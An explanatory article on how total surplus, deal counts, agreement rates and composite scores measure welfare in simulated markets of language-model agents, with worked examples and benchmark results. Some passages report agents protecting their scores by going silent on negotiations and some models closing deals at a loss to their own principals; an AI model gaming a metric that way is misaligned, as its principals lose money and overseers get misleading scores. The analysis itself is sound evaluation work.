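# Total surplus and deal counts as measures of welfare in markets and negotiations among language-model agents

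## Gains from trade and the measures built on them

Software agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now shop, sell and haggle for people and firms. Researchers study how these agents deal with one another by putting them in simulated markets and negotiations. They summarize the results with a few measures: the number of deals, the money exchanged, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement, the buyers' combined gain, or the combined gain of buyers and sellers. Economists call the last of these total surplus and have used it for more than a century to measure welfare, meaning how well off an arrangement leaves people. Counts of deals and sums of money show how much trading took place, which may or may not have left anyone better off.

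### Inside a simulated market

Every agent in such a market has a principal, the person or firm it trades for. In most experiments the principal exists only as a few lines of instructions. These describe what the principal wants and usually state a reservation price, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Each agent knows its own reservation price and has to guess the other side's.

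Agents act through tools, which are commands that the simulation software carries out. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents five tools: search for businesses, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. A customer's agent might search for Mexican restaurants, ask a few of them about parking, receive proposals that list dishes and prices, and close a deal by paying for one.

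In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) have one buyer and one seller bargain over one item for at most ten rounds. The agents use some tools to make and answer formal offers and a separate one to chat. This makes payoffs easier to measure, because in free conversation a mention of "$40" could be a binding offer, a hypothetical, or a remark about the usual price, and computing a payoff from it would require guessing.

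The experimenter knows both sides' reservation prices, while each agent knows only its own. Bergemann and colleagues drew each seller's reservation price at random from between 60% and 90% of the item's historical low price, and each buyer's from a wider range, so they knew before a negotiation began how much, if anything, the pair could gain from trading. The economist Vernon Smith used the same approach in laboratory market experiments published in 1962, in which each human trader knew only their own value or cost. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. Their software allows agents to trade at a loss, so an agent told to buy for no more than $2 can still pay $3.

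### Why the price cancels

The gains from trade are *b* − *s*, where *b* is the buyer's reservation price and *s* is the seller's. If *b* is greater than *s*, any price between them leaves both sides better off. These prices make up the bargaining range, which many papers call the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). If *s* is greater, the gains are negative, no price suits both sides, and the best result is no deal.

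A deal at price *p* gives the buyer a payoff of *b* − *p* and the seller a payoff of *p* − *s*. Walking away gives each of them zero. A deal is individually rational if it leaves neither side worse off than no deal, which here means that neither payoff is negative. Adding the two payoffs gives

(*b* − *p*) + (*p* − *s*) = *b* − *s*

and the price has dropped out. The same happens with any number of deals. Total surplus is the sum of *b* − *s* over all of them, however high or low the prices. Consumer surplus, the sum of the buyers' payoffs, and producer surplus, the sum of the sellers', do depend on prices, and a dollar on the price moves a dollar from one to the other. Within a single deal, the buyer's surplus share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*).

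Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10 and a seller would accept as little as $1, so the gains from trade are $9. At a price of $2 the buyer keeps eight ninths of the gains, and at $9 only one ninth. If the buyer's agent mistakenly agrees to $12, its principal loses $2 and the seller gains $11, but the sum is still $9. Total surplus alone therefore does not show whether a deal was individually irrational.

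Price cancels out of total surplus only if the seller receives everything the buyer pays, with no fee going to a platform outside the sum, and price is the only thing under negotiation. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) let agents also bargain over delivery times and return policies, and point out that these terms can create surplus, while price only redistributes it. If fast delivery is worth $3 to the buyer and costs the seller $1, agreeing on it adds $2 to the total. The algebra also takes the set of deals as given, though prices help determine who trades.

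### An example market

In an example market, four buyers and four sellers can each trade one item. The buyers value the item at $10, $8, $6 and $4. The sellers' costs, the least they would accept, are $1, $3, $5 and $7.

The largest possible total surplus can be found by adding one buyer and one seller at a time, starting with the buyer who will pay the most and the seller who will accept the least. The $10 buyer and the $1 seller add $9, the $8 buyer and the $3 seller add $5, and the $6 buyer and the $5 seller add $1. The $4 buyer and the $7 seller would reduce the total by $3, so the maximum is $9 + $5 + $1 = $15, from three deals.

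This requires no central organizer. At any single price from $5 to $6, the three buyers who would pay the most are willing to buy, the three sellers who would accept the least are willing to sell, and the remaining buyer and seller stay out. At exactly $5 or $6, one trader only breaks even. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium. Below $5 the third seller withdraws, and above $6 the third buyer does. At $7, only two buyers are left and the total surplus cannot exceed 14.

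Within the range from $5 to $6, price only divides the 15:

| Single price | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' surplus | Total surplus | Transaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $9.00 | $6.00 | $15 | $15.00 |
| $5.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $15 | $16.50 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $15 | $18.00 |

Transaction value, the sum of the prices paid, rises by $3 from the top row to the bottom. The buyers lose exactly that amount.

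In markets of language-model agents, two trading rules can also produce nearly the same total surplus but divide it very differently. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) compares trading rules by the share of possible surplus that agents realize. That share was 22.1 percentage points lower when sellers posted prices, and 22.4 points lower when buyers did, than in a call market, which collects everyone's bids and offers and clears them together. Buyers kept 83.7% of the realized surplus when sellers posted prices, but 14.3% when buyers posted them.

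### The measures in use

Some published figures require only a log of the deals and negotiations. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which agents traded employees' own belongings, produced 186 deals with a total transaction value of just over $4,000, and neither number depends on what the goods were worth to anyone. The agreement rate, which is the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal, can also be computed from the log. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining in supply chains, reports it alongside two versions of efficiency, one of which discounts the surplus for every round the agents took to reach a deal.

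The remaining measures require the reservation prices. The headline measure in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of agents that run an online business, is the share of the bargaining range that an agent captures in the deals it closes. The benchmark does not weight that share by quantity, so a good price on one unit counts as much as a good price on a thousand. Bansal and colleagues add up the buyers' payoffs and call the sum consumer welfare. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports both sides' surplus, which in its simplest market totals 260 per period at every price. Struski and colleagues divide the realized total surplus by the largest possible one to get allocative efficiency.

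The table's third column applies each measure to three deals in the example market, all at $5.50. The $10 buyer trades with the $1 seller, the $8 buyer with the $3 seller, and the $6 buyer with the $5 seller.

| Measure | What it adds up | Example market at $5.50 | A study that reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal count | One for every completed transaction | 3 | Anthropic |
| Transaction value | The prices paid in all deals | $16.50 | Anthropic |
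| Agreement rate | Negotiations that end in a deal, divided by all negotiations | 75%, if the $4 buyer and the $7 seller also negotiate and fail | *When LLM Agents Negotiate* |
| One side's surplus share | That side's payoff, divided by the deal's gains from trade | 50% in each deal | *E-Commerce Bench* |
| Summed buyer payoffs | Value received minus price paid, over all purchases | $7.50 | Bansal and colleagues |
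| Total surplus | Gains from trade, over all deals | $15 | *How language model agents reshape price competition* |
| Allocative efficiency | Total surplus, divided by the largest total surplus possible | 100% | Struski and colleagues |
| Composite score | Points for closing, for the quality of the deal and for speed | 100 for the $10 buyer and the $1 seller, if they agree in the first round | Liu and colleagues |

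Composite scores are the hardest to interpret because their designers choose the weights. The GlobalScore of Liu and colleagues gives a valid deal 10 points for closing, 10 for efficiency and up to 80 for quality, then reduces the total by 1% for each round after the first. Quality is 4 × *r*<sub>b</sub> × *r*<sub>s</sub>, where *r*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>s</sub> are the two sides' payoffs as fractions of the largest joint surplus available. Quality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agents capture all of that surplus and split it evenly.

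For the $10 buyer and the $1 seller, a first-round deal at $5.50 scores 100 by this measure. A deal at $9 produces the same total surplus but scores about 52. A pair that split its gains evenly but wasted 37% of the possible surplus on poor delivery and return terms would also score about 52, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether a deal was lopsided or wasteful. A deal that gives one side all the gains still scores 20, while failing to agree within the twenty rounds allowed scores roughly −2.6.

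### Adding dollars across people

Summing payoffs to measure welfare assumes that money measures how much a deal is worth to someone. A reservation price reflects what a person would pay, which depends partly on the person's wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* gives the example of a poor man, Tom, and a wealthy one, Bill, and says it is unclear why their willingness to pay should put their well-being on a common scale. The $10 buyer in the example market may want the item more than the $4 buyer does, or may just be richer. The outcome with the largest total surplus gives the item to the $10 buyer either way. This problem matters whenever someone treats the total as evidence about real users, even if the principals in the simulation are invented and so neither rich nor poor.

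Total surplus also counts a dollar the same for everyone. The British economist John Hicks objected in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) that any aggregate must weight its parts, and that equal weights were "just one possible system of weights like the rest". He complained that Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, the leading figures of the older approach, had not accounted for the fact that an extra pound may mean more to a poor person than to a rich one.

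Hicks preferred to avoid the problem by using a method Nicholas Kaldor had proposed earlier the same year. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Kaldor was answering Roy Harrod, who had discussed the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports. Harrod argued that one could say the community gained more than the landlords lost only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor denied that the question required any such comparison between people. A change passes what economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. If payoffs are in money and money can move freely between people, a change passes exactly when it raises total surplus. This is the main justification for using total surplus as a measure of welfare.

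A change can pass the test even if the winners never compensate the losers. Suppose that in the example market the $1 and $3 sellers first sell to the $10 and $8 buyers for $4 each. The buyers' surplus is $10 and the sellers' is $4, for a total of $14. The market then moves to three deals at $6 each. The buyers' surplus falls to $6, the sellers' rises to $9, and the total rises to $15. The change passes the test because the $1 and $3 sellers could each hand back the $2 they gained, and the $5 seller would still be $1 ahead. If they hand nothing back, the two original buyers are each $2 worse off and the new buyer gains nothing, even though deal count, transaction value and total surplus have all risen. Every deal is also individually rational, because that standard compares a deal only with no deal, not with the better terms a buyer had before.

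Hicks knew that the compensation was usually hypothetical. He wrote that past reforms had mostly gone through without it and had left "a roll of victims". He considered whether to pay compensation in a given case a question of distribution, and he saw no generally acceptable principle for answering it. A simulated market normally has no step in which winners pay losers, so a rise in its total surplus shows at most that the winners could have compensated the losers.

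Total surplus also covers only the two parties to each deal. It leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits to anyone else, unless the researcher adds them. In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) subtract unpriced externalities from the surplus of buyers and sellers in a simulated data market.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. It applies to deal counts and surplus totals because developers who train or select agents by either figure reward every way of raising it, including ways that don't benefit the principals.

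## Deal counts and agreement rates

The easiest way to summarize a simulated market is to count the deals, as Anthropic did for Project Deal, or to report the agreement rate. Neither figure reliably tracks total surplus, because one large deal can be worth more than a hundred small ones, and selling an item to one buyer can prevent a sale to another who values it more.

### How a fourth deal can lower the total

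The largest possible total surplus in the example market is $15, from three deals. The eight traders can also make four deals, but the total surplus is then only $12. The $10 buyer trades with the $7 seller, the $8 buyer with the $5 seller, the $6 buyer with the $3 seller, and the $4 buyer with the $1 seller. Each deal produces $3 of surplus and leaves both sides better off.

The table compares the four-deal outcome with the three best deals and with an outcome in which only the top two buyers and the two cheapest sellers trade. In the four-deal outcome, each pair settles halfway between its reservation prices, at $8.50, $6.50, $4.50 and $2.50. All other deals are at $5.50. The agreement rates assume that four pairs negotiate in every case.

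| Buyers and sellers who trade | Deal count | Agreement rate | Transaction value | Total surplus | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $8 with $1 and $3 | 2 | 50% | $11.00 | $14 | 93% |
| $10, $8 and $6 with $1, $3 and $5 | 3 | 75% | $16.50 | $15 | 100% |
| All eight traders | 4 | 100% | $22.00 | $12 | 80% |

The four-deal outcome ranks first of the three by deal count, agreement rate and transaction value, but last by total surplus, behind even the outcome with two deals.

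Total surplus depends on who trades, and the pairing makes no further difference. It equals what the item is worth to the buyers who get one, minus the costs of the sellers who give one up. When all eight trade, that is

(10 + 8 + 6 + 4) − (1 + 3 + 5 + 7) = 28 − 16 = 12

There are 24 ways to pair every buyer with a seller. In eight of them, all four deals benefit both sides, and the total surplus is $12. This is $3 less than in the best outcome, because the fourth deal brings in the $4 buyer and the $7 seller, who would never trade with each other. They can both trade only because the $7 seller is paired with a buyer who has a high reservation price, and the $4 buyer with a seller who has low costs.

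This result can occur when agents haggle in separate pairs and do not see one another's prices. A single market price could not produce it, since the $4 buyer pays at most $4 and the $7 seller takes at least $7. The $10 buyer pays $8.50 to the $7 seller, while the $1 seller sells an identical item for $2.50. The $10 buyer and the $1 seller would both have done better trading with each other at any price between $2.50 and $8.50.

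In the four-deal outcome, every trader gains $1.50. With three deals at $5.50, the $10 buyer and the $1 seller gain $4.50 each, and two traders gain nothing. Someone who gives extra weight to those two traders, as Hicks's remark about weights allows, could prefer the four-deal outcome. But that person would have to look at the individual payoffs, which can't be worked out from the number of deals.

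### Splitting and resale

Agents can also raise a deal count without changing who ends up with what. Say a buyer would pay $60 for a case of six bottles and the seller would accept $36. One deal at $48 produces a total surplus of $24. If the agents trade the bottles one at a time at $8 each, the count rises from one to six, but the transaction value stays at $48 and the total surplus at $24. If a second pair of agents negotiates once and fails, splitting the case raises the market's agreement rate from 50% (one of two) to 86% (six of seven).

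This assumes that each bottle is worth a sixth of the case. If a buyer needs a complete set, such as all the parts of a machine, splitting can leave them with only half of it, which can reduce the surplus.

Resale raises transaction value as well. Take an item worth $2 to its first owner, $5 to its second and $9 to its third. If the first owner sells directly to the third for $6, there is one deal and the total surplus is $9 − $2 = $7. If the first owner sells to the second for $4, who then sells to the third for $7, there are two deals and the transaction value is $11. The total surplus is

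(5 − 2) + (9 − 5) = 9 − 2 = 7

The middle owner's value cancels, much as prices do. This owner makes $3 as a go-between, out of the same $7.

The second and third owners could then sell the item back and forth at $7 for as long as the simulation runs. Each round trip adds two deals and $14 of transaction value but no net surplus. The sale back reduces surplus by $4, because the item moves from someone who values it at $9 to someone who values it at $5, and the repurchase restores the $4.

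Total surplus measures the gains from resale correctly only if the researcher gives each owner the same value as a buyer and as a seller. Suppose an item is worth $2 to its first owner, $5 to a dealer who keeps it, and $9 to the final buyer, so moving it from the first owner to the last creates $7. A dealer who expects to resell it at $7 might pay up to $7. If the software records the dealer's value as $7 when buying and $5 when selling, the measured surplus is (7 − 2) + (9 − 5) = $9, which is $2 too high. Statisticians who calculate national income avoid a similar problem by adding up the value added at each step instead of the sales.

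### What an agreement rate weighs

An agreement rate accounts for failed negotiations, but it gives every negotiation the same weight. Suppose one negotiation has a bargaining range of $2 and another has a range of $200. If only one ends in a deal, the agreement rate is 50% whichever one it is, but the agents realize about 1% of the $202 available if it is the first and 99% if it is the second.

Averaging surplus shares has the same problem because it gives every negotiation equal weight. A buyer's agent that keeps half of the $2 range and fails in the other negotiation has an average share of 25%, but it has gained its principal only $1 out of a possible $202. Dividing the total dollars gained by the total dollars available solves this, but it lets a few large negotiations dominate the result. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent can bargain at all may therefore prefer equal weights,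 though they are misleading as a measure of how much the principals gained.

The agreement rate also depends on the choice of denominator. When each negotiation is counted separately, a careful buyer who asks four sellers for their best price and buys from the cheapest has an agreement rate of 25%, while a buyer who accepts the first seller's first offer has a rate of 100%.

### TERMS-Bench

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far agreement rates and bargaining results can diverge. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single price. Earlier tests usually had two language models negotiate with each other, so a good result could come from either a capable agent or a weak opponent. TERMS-Bench instead pairs every agent with the same simulated counterpart.

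At the start of each negotiation, the software draws the counterpart's reservation price, its urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, none of which the agent can see. Formulas then determine how likely the counterpart is to accept an offer, what it offers in return and when it walks away. The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its reservation price. A language model puts these decisions into words but cannot change them. Six versions of the counterpart differ in how strongly they react to the agent's concessions and in whether the tone of their messages reveals their stance.

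Zhang and colleagues ran each of 13 language models through the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In 600 of these, the reservation prices did not overlap, and almost every agent correctly ended all of them without a deal. The main results come from the other 1,200. The researchers also tested three rules under which an agent concedes 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to its own reservation price with each offer. Under the 30% rule, a buyer with a limit of $100 who opens at $40 next offers $58, then $70.60, then $79.42. Each step depends only on the buyer's own last offer and limit.

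The headline measure is surplus efficiency, the average fraction of the bargaining range that the agent keeps for its principal, with a failed negotiation counting as zero. It is the product of two other figures:

surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average surplus share in the agreed deals

The table gives these for five of the models and all three rules.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus share per agreed deal | Surplus efficiency |
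|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Rule conceding 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Rule conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest agreement rate of the 13 models but ranks twelfth in surplus efficiency. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 ranks twelfth in agreement rate and second in surplus efficiency. In an average deal with a bargaining range of $100, Claude Opus 4.6 would keep about $70, Doubao $52 and the 30% rule $39. The rule closes as many deals as Doubao, so an agreement rate of 99.9% is not evidence that an agent can bargain.

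The agreement rates do show a serious failure by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which misses almost half of the possible deals. It keeps a larger share per deal than the 1% and 10% rules but still ends up behind both overall. Agreeing more often doesn't have to mean keeping less of each deal. Among the three rules, the one that concedes fastest has both the highest agreement rate and the largest share.

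To measure the room for improvement, Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy against their simulated counterpart, called an oracle. The oracle is given the formulas and the odds of each hidden trait. It updates those odds after every move and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which it calculates by working backward from the last round. GLM-5.1 reaches 76.8% of the oracle's result, Claude Opus 4.6 76.3%, Doubao 56.6% and the 30% rule 42.7%. These percentages apply to one simulator, and a human counterpart might reward quite different behavior.

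Zhang and colleagues ran further experiments to find the causes of the shortfall. Giving the agents the exact odds of the counterpart's hidden traits closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the oracle, and left GPT-4o-mini slightly worse off. Revealing the traits outright more than closed the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-4o-mini still could not use the information to make better offers. All 13 models also kept less, by up to 0.063 of the range, when the counterpart's tone honestly reflected its stance than when the tone was neutral. They attribute this to agents conceding too much to a friendly counterpart and reacting badly to a pushy one. Agreement rates, nearly all above 95%, would not show any of these differences.

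The ranking of eleven of the models also changed little when the software took its prices from the sales histories of 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

### From shares to dollars

Surplus efficiency gives every negotiation the same weight, so it shares the weakness of the $2 and $200 example. A commercial version of TERMS-Bench avoids this by having the agent buy lots of 1 to 50 units for resale and counting its profit in dollars. Its main measure, regret, is the fraction of the possible profit that the agent fails to earn, summed over every negotiation in which a profit was possible:

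regret = 1 − (profit earned ÷ largest possible profit)

Across 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best simple rule earned $48,776, although both walked away equally often. Claude missed 29% of the possible profit, the rule missed 50% and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. GPT-4o-mini walked away from two thirds of the negotiations, and nearly a third of the deals it closed lost money. Its average profit margin gave little indication of these poor results, because the weakest agents all had margins of about 26%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that profit summed over all feasible scenarios is more informative than an average over closed deals.

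Another version runs the negotiations one after another, charges the agent running costs and ends the session if the agent runs out of cash. Five of the seven models in this test finished with an average of between $380 and $443. Grok 4.20 averaged $110, with one of its four sessions ending in bankruptcy. In the main test, it had nearly matched GPT-5.5, one of those five models, with an agreement rate of 99.1% against 99.2% and a surplus efficiency of 0.601 against 0.606. Four sessions are too few to estimate how often Grok would go bankrupt, but they illustrate how small losses per deal can add up when an agent has to cover its running costs from its earnings.

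### One principal's share and the joint gain

Negotiations in TERMS-Bench involve one item, two parties and only the price to settle, so any deal inside the bargaining range realizes the whole joint gain. Doubao's principals collected less than Claude's, but the simulated counterparts collected correspondingly more. Doubao, Claude Opus 4.6 and the 30% rule all realized about 99% or more of the available total surplus, unless their few failures fell on the widest ranges. The results therefore do not prove that agreement rates are a poor measure of total surplus.

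Surplus efficiency can also favor one agent over another when society as a whole has no reason to. The two sides' shares of any deal add up to one, so if every trader used Claude Opus 4.6, they could not all keep 70% of the gains, and their average share would be one half. Total surplus would therefore stay about the same if everyone switched from Doubao to Claude. The oracle is the most extreme case, since the published percentages imply that it keeps roughly nine tenths of the bargaining range and leaves the other side one tenth.

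TERMS-Bench shows that the agreement rate does not measure how well an agent serves one principal's interest. This matters to a firm choosing an agent to negotiate its purchases, because Doubao would cost it about $18 more than Claude on every $100 of bargaining range. A marketplace designer who wants as many worthwhile trades as possible could reasonably look at agreement rates in this setting, and would be right to worry about GPT-4o-mini. But the rate becomes unreliable for that designer when traders have alternatives, as in the four-deal outcome, or when bargaining ranges differ greatly in size.

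### The opposite problem in E-Commerce Bench

An agent judged only on the quality of its closed deals can take one excellent deal, abandon every other negotiation and end up with a near-perfect average. *E-Commerce Bench*, published in August 2026, acknowledges this flaw in its headline measure, the average surplus share per agreed deal with honest suppliers, and records the agreement rate next to it as a safeguard.

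The benchmark gives an agent ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online stores, buying stock from suppliers and reselling it. The suppliers bargain by formulas adapted from TERMS-Bench. One supplier quotes ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75, but would accept as little as ¥101.27. An agent that accepts the quote captures 51% of the range between the supplier's minimum and the market price. Across all honest suppliers, accepting the opening quote yields a score of about 0.50. The 18 models tested score between 0.596 and 0.811, so a model's margin above 0.50 is a better measure of its bargaining than the score itself.

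Agreement rates barely distinguish these models. Each reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. The models also opened 1,610 negotiations that they never finished, 10.9% of the total, and the benchmark leaves these out of its rates. Counting them as failures would lower the overall agreement rate, with honest and fraudulent suppliers together, from 99.3% to 88.5%. Some of the abandoned suppliers were fraudulent, and dropping those was wise. But the safeguard is incomplete, because an agent can protect both its agreement rate and its average share by going silent instead of saying no.

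A second measure divides the total surplus an agent gained, in yuan, by what it would have gained by closing every concluded honest negotiation at the supplier's lowest price. Using totals gives more weight to negotiations with a wide bargaining range, but the measure still ignores how many units the agent bought. Claude Opus 4.7 leads Fable5, another Anthropic model, by 0.811 to 0.772 in surplus share per agreed deal. By the second measure, the lead shrinks to 77.4% against 77.1%, partly because Claude Opus 4.7 rejected more deals, which count as zero here.

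The benchmark also counts the deals each agent closes, as a measure of volume that helps readers compare the averages, but does not score them. Its results give several reasons not to. More than 70% of the deals with honest suppliers were repeat orders of the same item from the same supplier, so the count depends heavily on whether an agent restocks in many small orders or a few large ones. The repeat orders often didn't get good prices either. For 16 of the 18 models, their prices exceeded the best price the agent had already obtained by more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. The count also includes 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, almost 9% of the total.

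The table compares five of the models. The primary score is the money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Deals closed per run | Surplus share per agreed deal | Final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 282 | 0.672 | ¥1,431,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 | 0.811 | ¥259,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 129 | 0.654 | ¥190,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 0.777 | ¥190,000 |
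| GLM 5.2 at maximum reasoning effort | 199 | 0.632 | ¥115,000 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gets the best prices of all 18 models but finishes eighth in assets. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks seventh on price and finishes first in assets by a wide margin. GLM 5.2 closes well over twice as many deals as Claude Opus 4.7 but ends the year with less than half as much money.

Deal counts are somewhat informative here. The seven models that ended with the most money all closed at least 177 deals per run, and of the other eleven, only GLM 5.2 at maximum effort did. But the higher deal counts may partly be a result of earning more, because an agent with more money can buy more stock.

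The benchmark values goods at their market price whether or not anyone buys them, so an agent can gain surplus from buying at a low price and still lose money. Qwen3.5-Plus captured 0.625 of the range per deal, about the same as several solvent models, but went bankrupt in four of its five runs. In one of the bankrupt runs, it filled four stores with stock in January, could not sell enough of it, and was out of business by May.

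### A score that rewards closing

Some benchmarks combine agreement and deal quality in one number. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026), a market simulation with several products, is one example. It is the first version, from February 2026, of the benchmark that later became *From Chats to Markets*. Zhang and colleagues describe its scoring as welfare-based, but the score also rewards agreement itself.

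In that first version, a valid deal earned 30 points for closing, 15 for efficiency and up to 55 for quality, with the same 1% discount per round as the later version. Any first-round deal inside the bargaining range therefore scored at least 45, even if one side took all the gains. The $10 buyer and the $1 seller from the example market would have scored 67 at a price of $9, compared with 52 under the later weights.

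The quality points were highest when the two sides split their joint gain evenly. They did not measure the size of that gain, which the agents could not change because they negotiated only over price. An even split may well be desirable, but the word "welfare" could lead a reader to expect a larger joint gain.

Liu and colleagues' separate scores for buyers and sellers also included the 45 points. A buyer's agent that paid its principal's full reservation price in the first round scored 45, while one that failed to reach a deal scored about −2.6. The principal gains nothing in either case. GPT-5.2 closed every deal and had an average buyer score of 58.5. After subtracting the 45 points and allowing for the discount, its buyers appear to have kept only a little over a quarter of the bargaining range.

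The points awarded for closing a deal also affect how the models compare. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 all reached agreement in 100% of the tasks, with overall scores between 81.7 and 86.9. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, agreed in 79.3% and scored 63.9. If each failure received the standard penalty, its completed deals must have averaged about 81 points. That is almost the same as GPT-5.2's average, so nearly all of the difference between the two models comes from deals that Qwen3-14B did not close.

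Those failures were real losses, since in 43.5% of them the two sides came within five dollars of each other. The size of the losses is hard to tell from the score, because the average gave each task the same weight even though the goods ranged in value from $350 to $120,000. Four of the five models did worst in the category that contained luxury watches and whole businesses.

The later version reduced the reward for agreement by lowering the points for closing and efficiency from 45 to 20. It also added terms such as delivery times, so a deal no longer guarantees the full joint gain. The best model in that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, realized on average 54% of the largest possible joint surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 realized 43% and GPT-5.4 41%, but GPT-5.4 had the higher overall score, 35.6 to 34.8. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 running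 out of time less often, which the score rewards. The difference in scores is small enough that it could disappear in another run, but which of the two models ranks higher depends on whether one counts agreements or gains.

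## Deals with nothing to gain, and training agents to close

In most of the negotiations described so far, the buyer would have paid more than the seller needed, so failing to agree meant missing a gain. When the seller's reservation price is higher than the buyer's, agreeing is a mistake. The $4 buyer and the $7 seller in the example market would lose a combined $3 at any price. At $5.50, each loses $1.50, and at $9, the seller gains $2 while the buyer loses $5. An agreement rate counts both deals as successes.

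A benchmark without such cases can't distinguish a good negotiator from an agent that accepts every offer. Including them but reporting a single agreement rate creates a different problem. Suppose a benchmark has 400 cases in which a deal would create $30 of surplus and 200 in which it would destroy $20.

| Pair of agents | Good deals closed | Losing deals closed | Agreement rate | Total surplus |
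|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 400 | 0 | 66.7% | $12,000 |
| Accepts everything | 400 | 200 | 100% | $8,000 |
| Overcautious | 320 | 0 | 53.3% | $9,600 |
| Makes both mistakes | 340 | 60 | 66.7% | $9,000 |

The pair that accepts everything has the highest agreement rate and the lowest total surplus. The last pair has the same agreement rate as the ideal one because it closed 60 losing deals and missed 60 good ones. Reporting agreement rates separately for cases where a deal can produce a gain and cases where it can't makes these errors visible. The ideal rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, though agents with private reservation prices cannot always reach 100% in the first.

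### Fifteen thousand negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues used this mix of 400 and 200 cases in their benchmark. One of their items is a hair dryer with a historical low price of $365 and a high of $430. Their sampling rule draws the seller's reservation price from between $219 and $329, and the buyer's from between $146 and $436. If the seller's is $300 and the buyer's is $200, any sale reduces total surplus by $100.

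Because formal offers are separate from chat, the software can check every deal against both reservation prices. The instructions prohibited deals at a loss and told agents to calculate their payoff before acting. They also included advice on bargaining, such as opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions.

The researchers tested five models, all since superseded: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both roles against all five, including itself, which made 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. In the table, agreement rates and surplus shares come from the cases with gains from trade. The "losing deals" columns show how often a model accepted a loss for its own principal in the cases without gains.

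| Model | Agreement rate as buyer | Surplus share as buyer | Losing deals as buyer | Agreement rate as seller | Surplus share as seller | Losing deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 0.1% | 95.6% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 0.2% | 95.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 35.1% | 0.1% | 92.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
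| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 0.4% | 94.9% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

Sellers usually kept more than half of the gains, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the rule that the seller names the first price. The seller's share depended on the model, at 67.7% when o3 bargained with itself and 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 did. When a deal could produce gains, every model broke its own limit less than 1% of the time.

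### Losses on the other side of the table

In cases with no gains from trade, o3 accepted a losing deal as a buyer 0.1% of the time, while the sellers it faced did so 5.0% of the time. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5%, DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%, and a second copy of o3 in none.

If o3 persuades the hair dryer's seller, whose limit is $300, to accept $180, o3's principal gains $20, the seller's principal loses $120, and the total surplus is −$100. A benchmark that measured only the buyer's payoff would count this as a small success. TERMS-Bench could not have detected this behavior either, because its simulated counterpart never breaks its limit. However, the models tested there made almost no deals that lost money for their own principals, which suggests that 2026 models protect their principals well.

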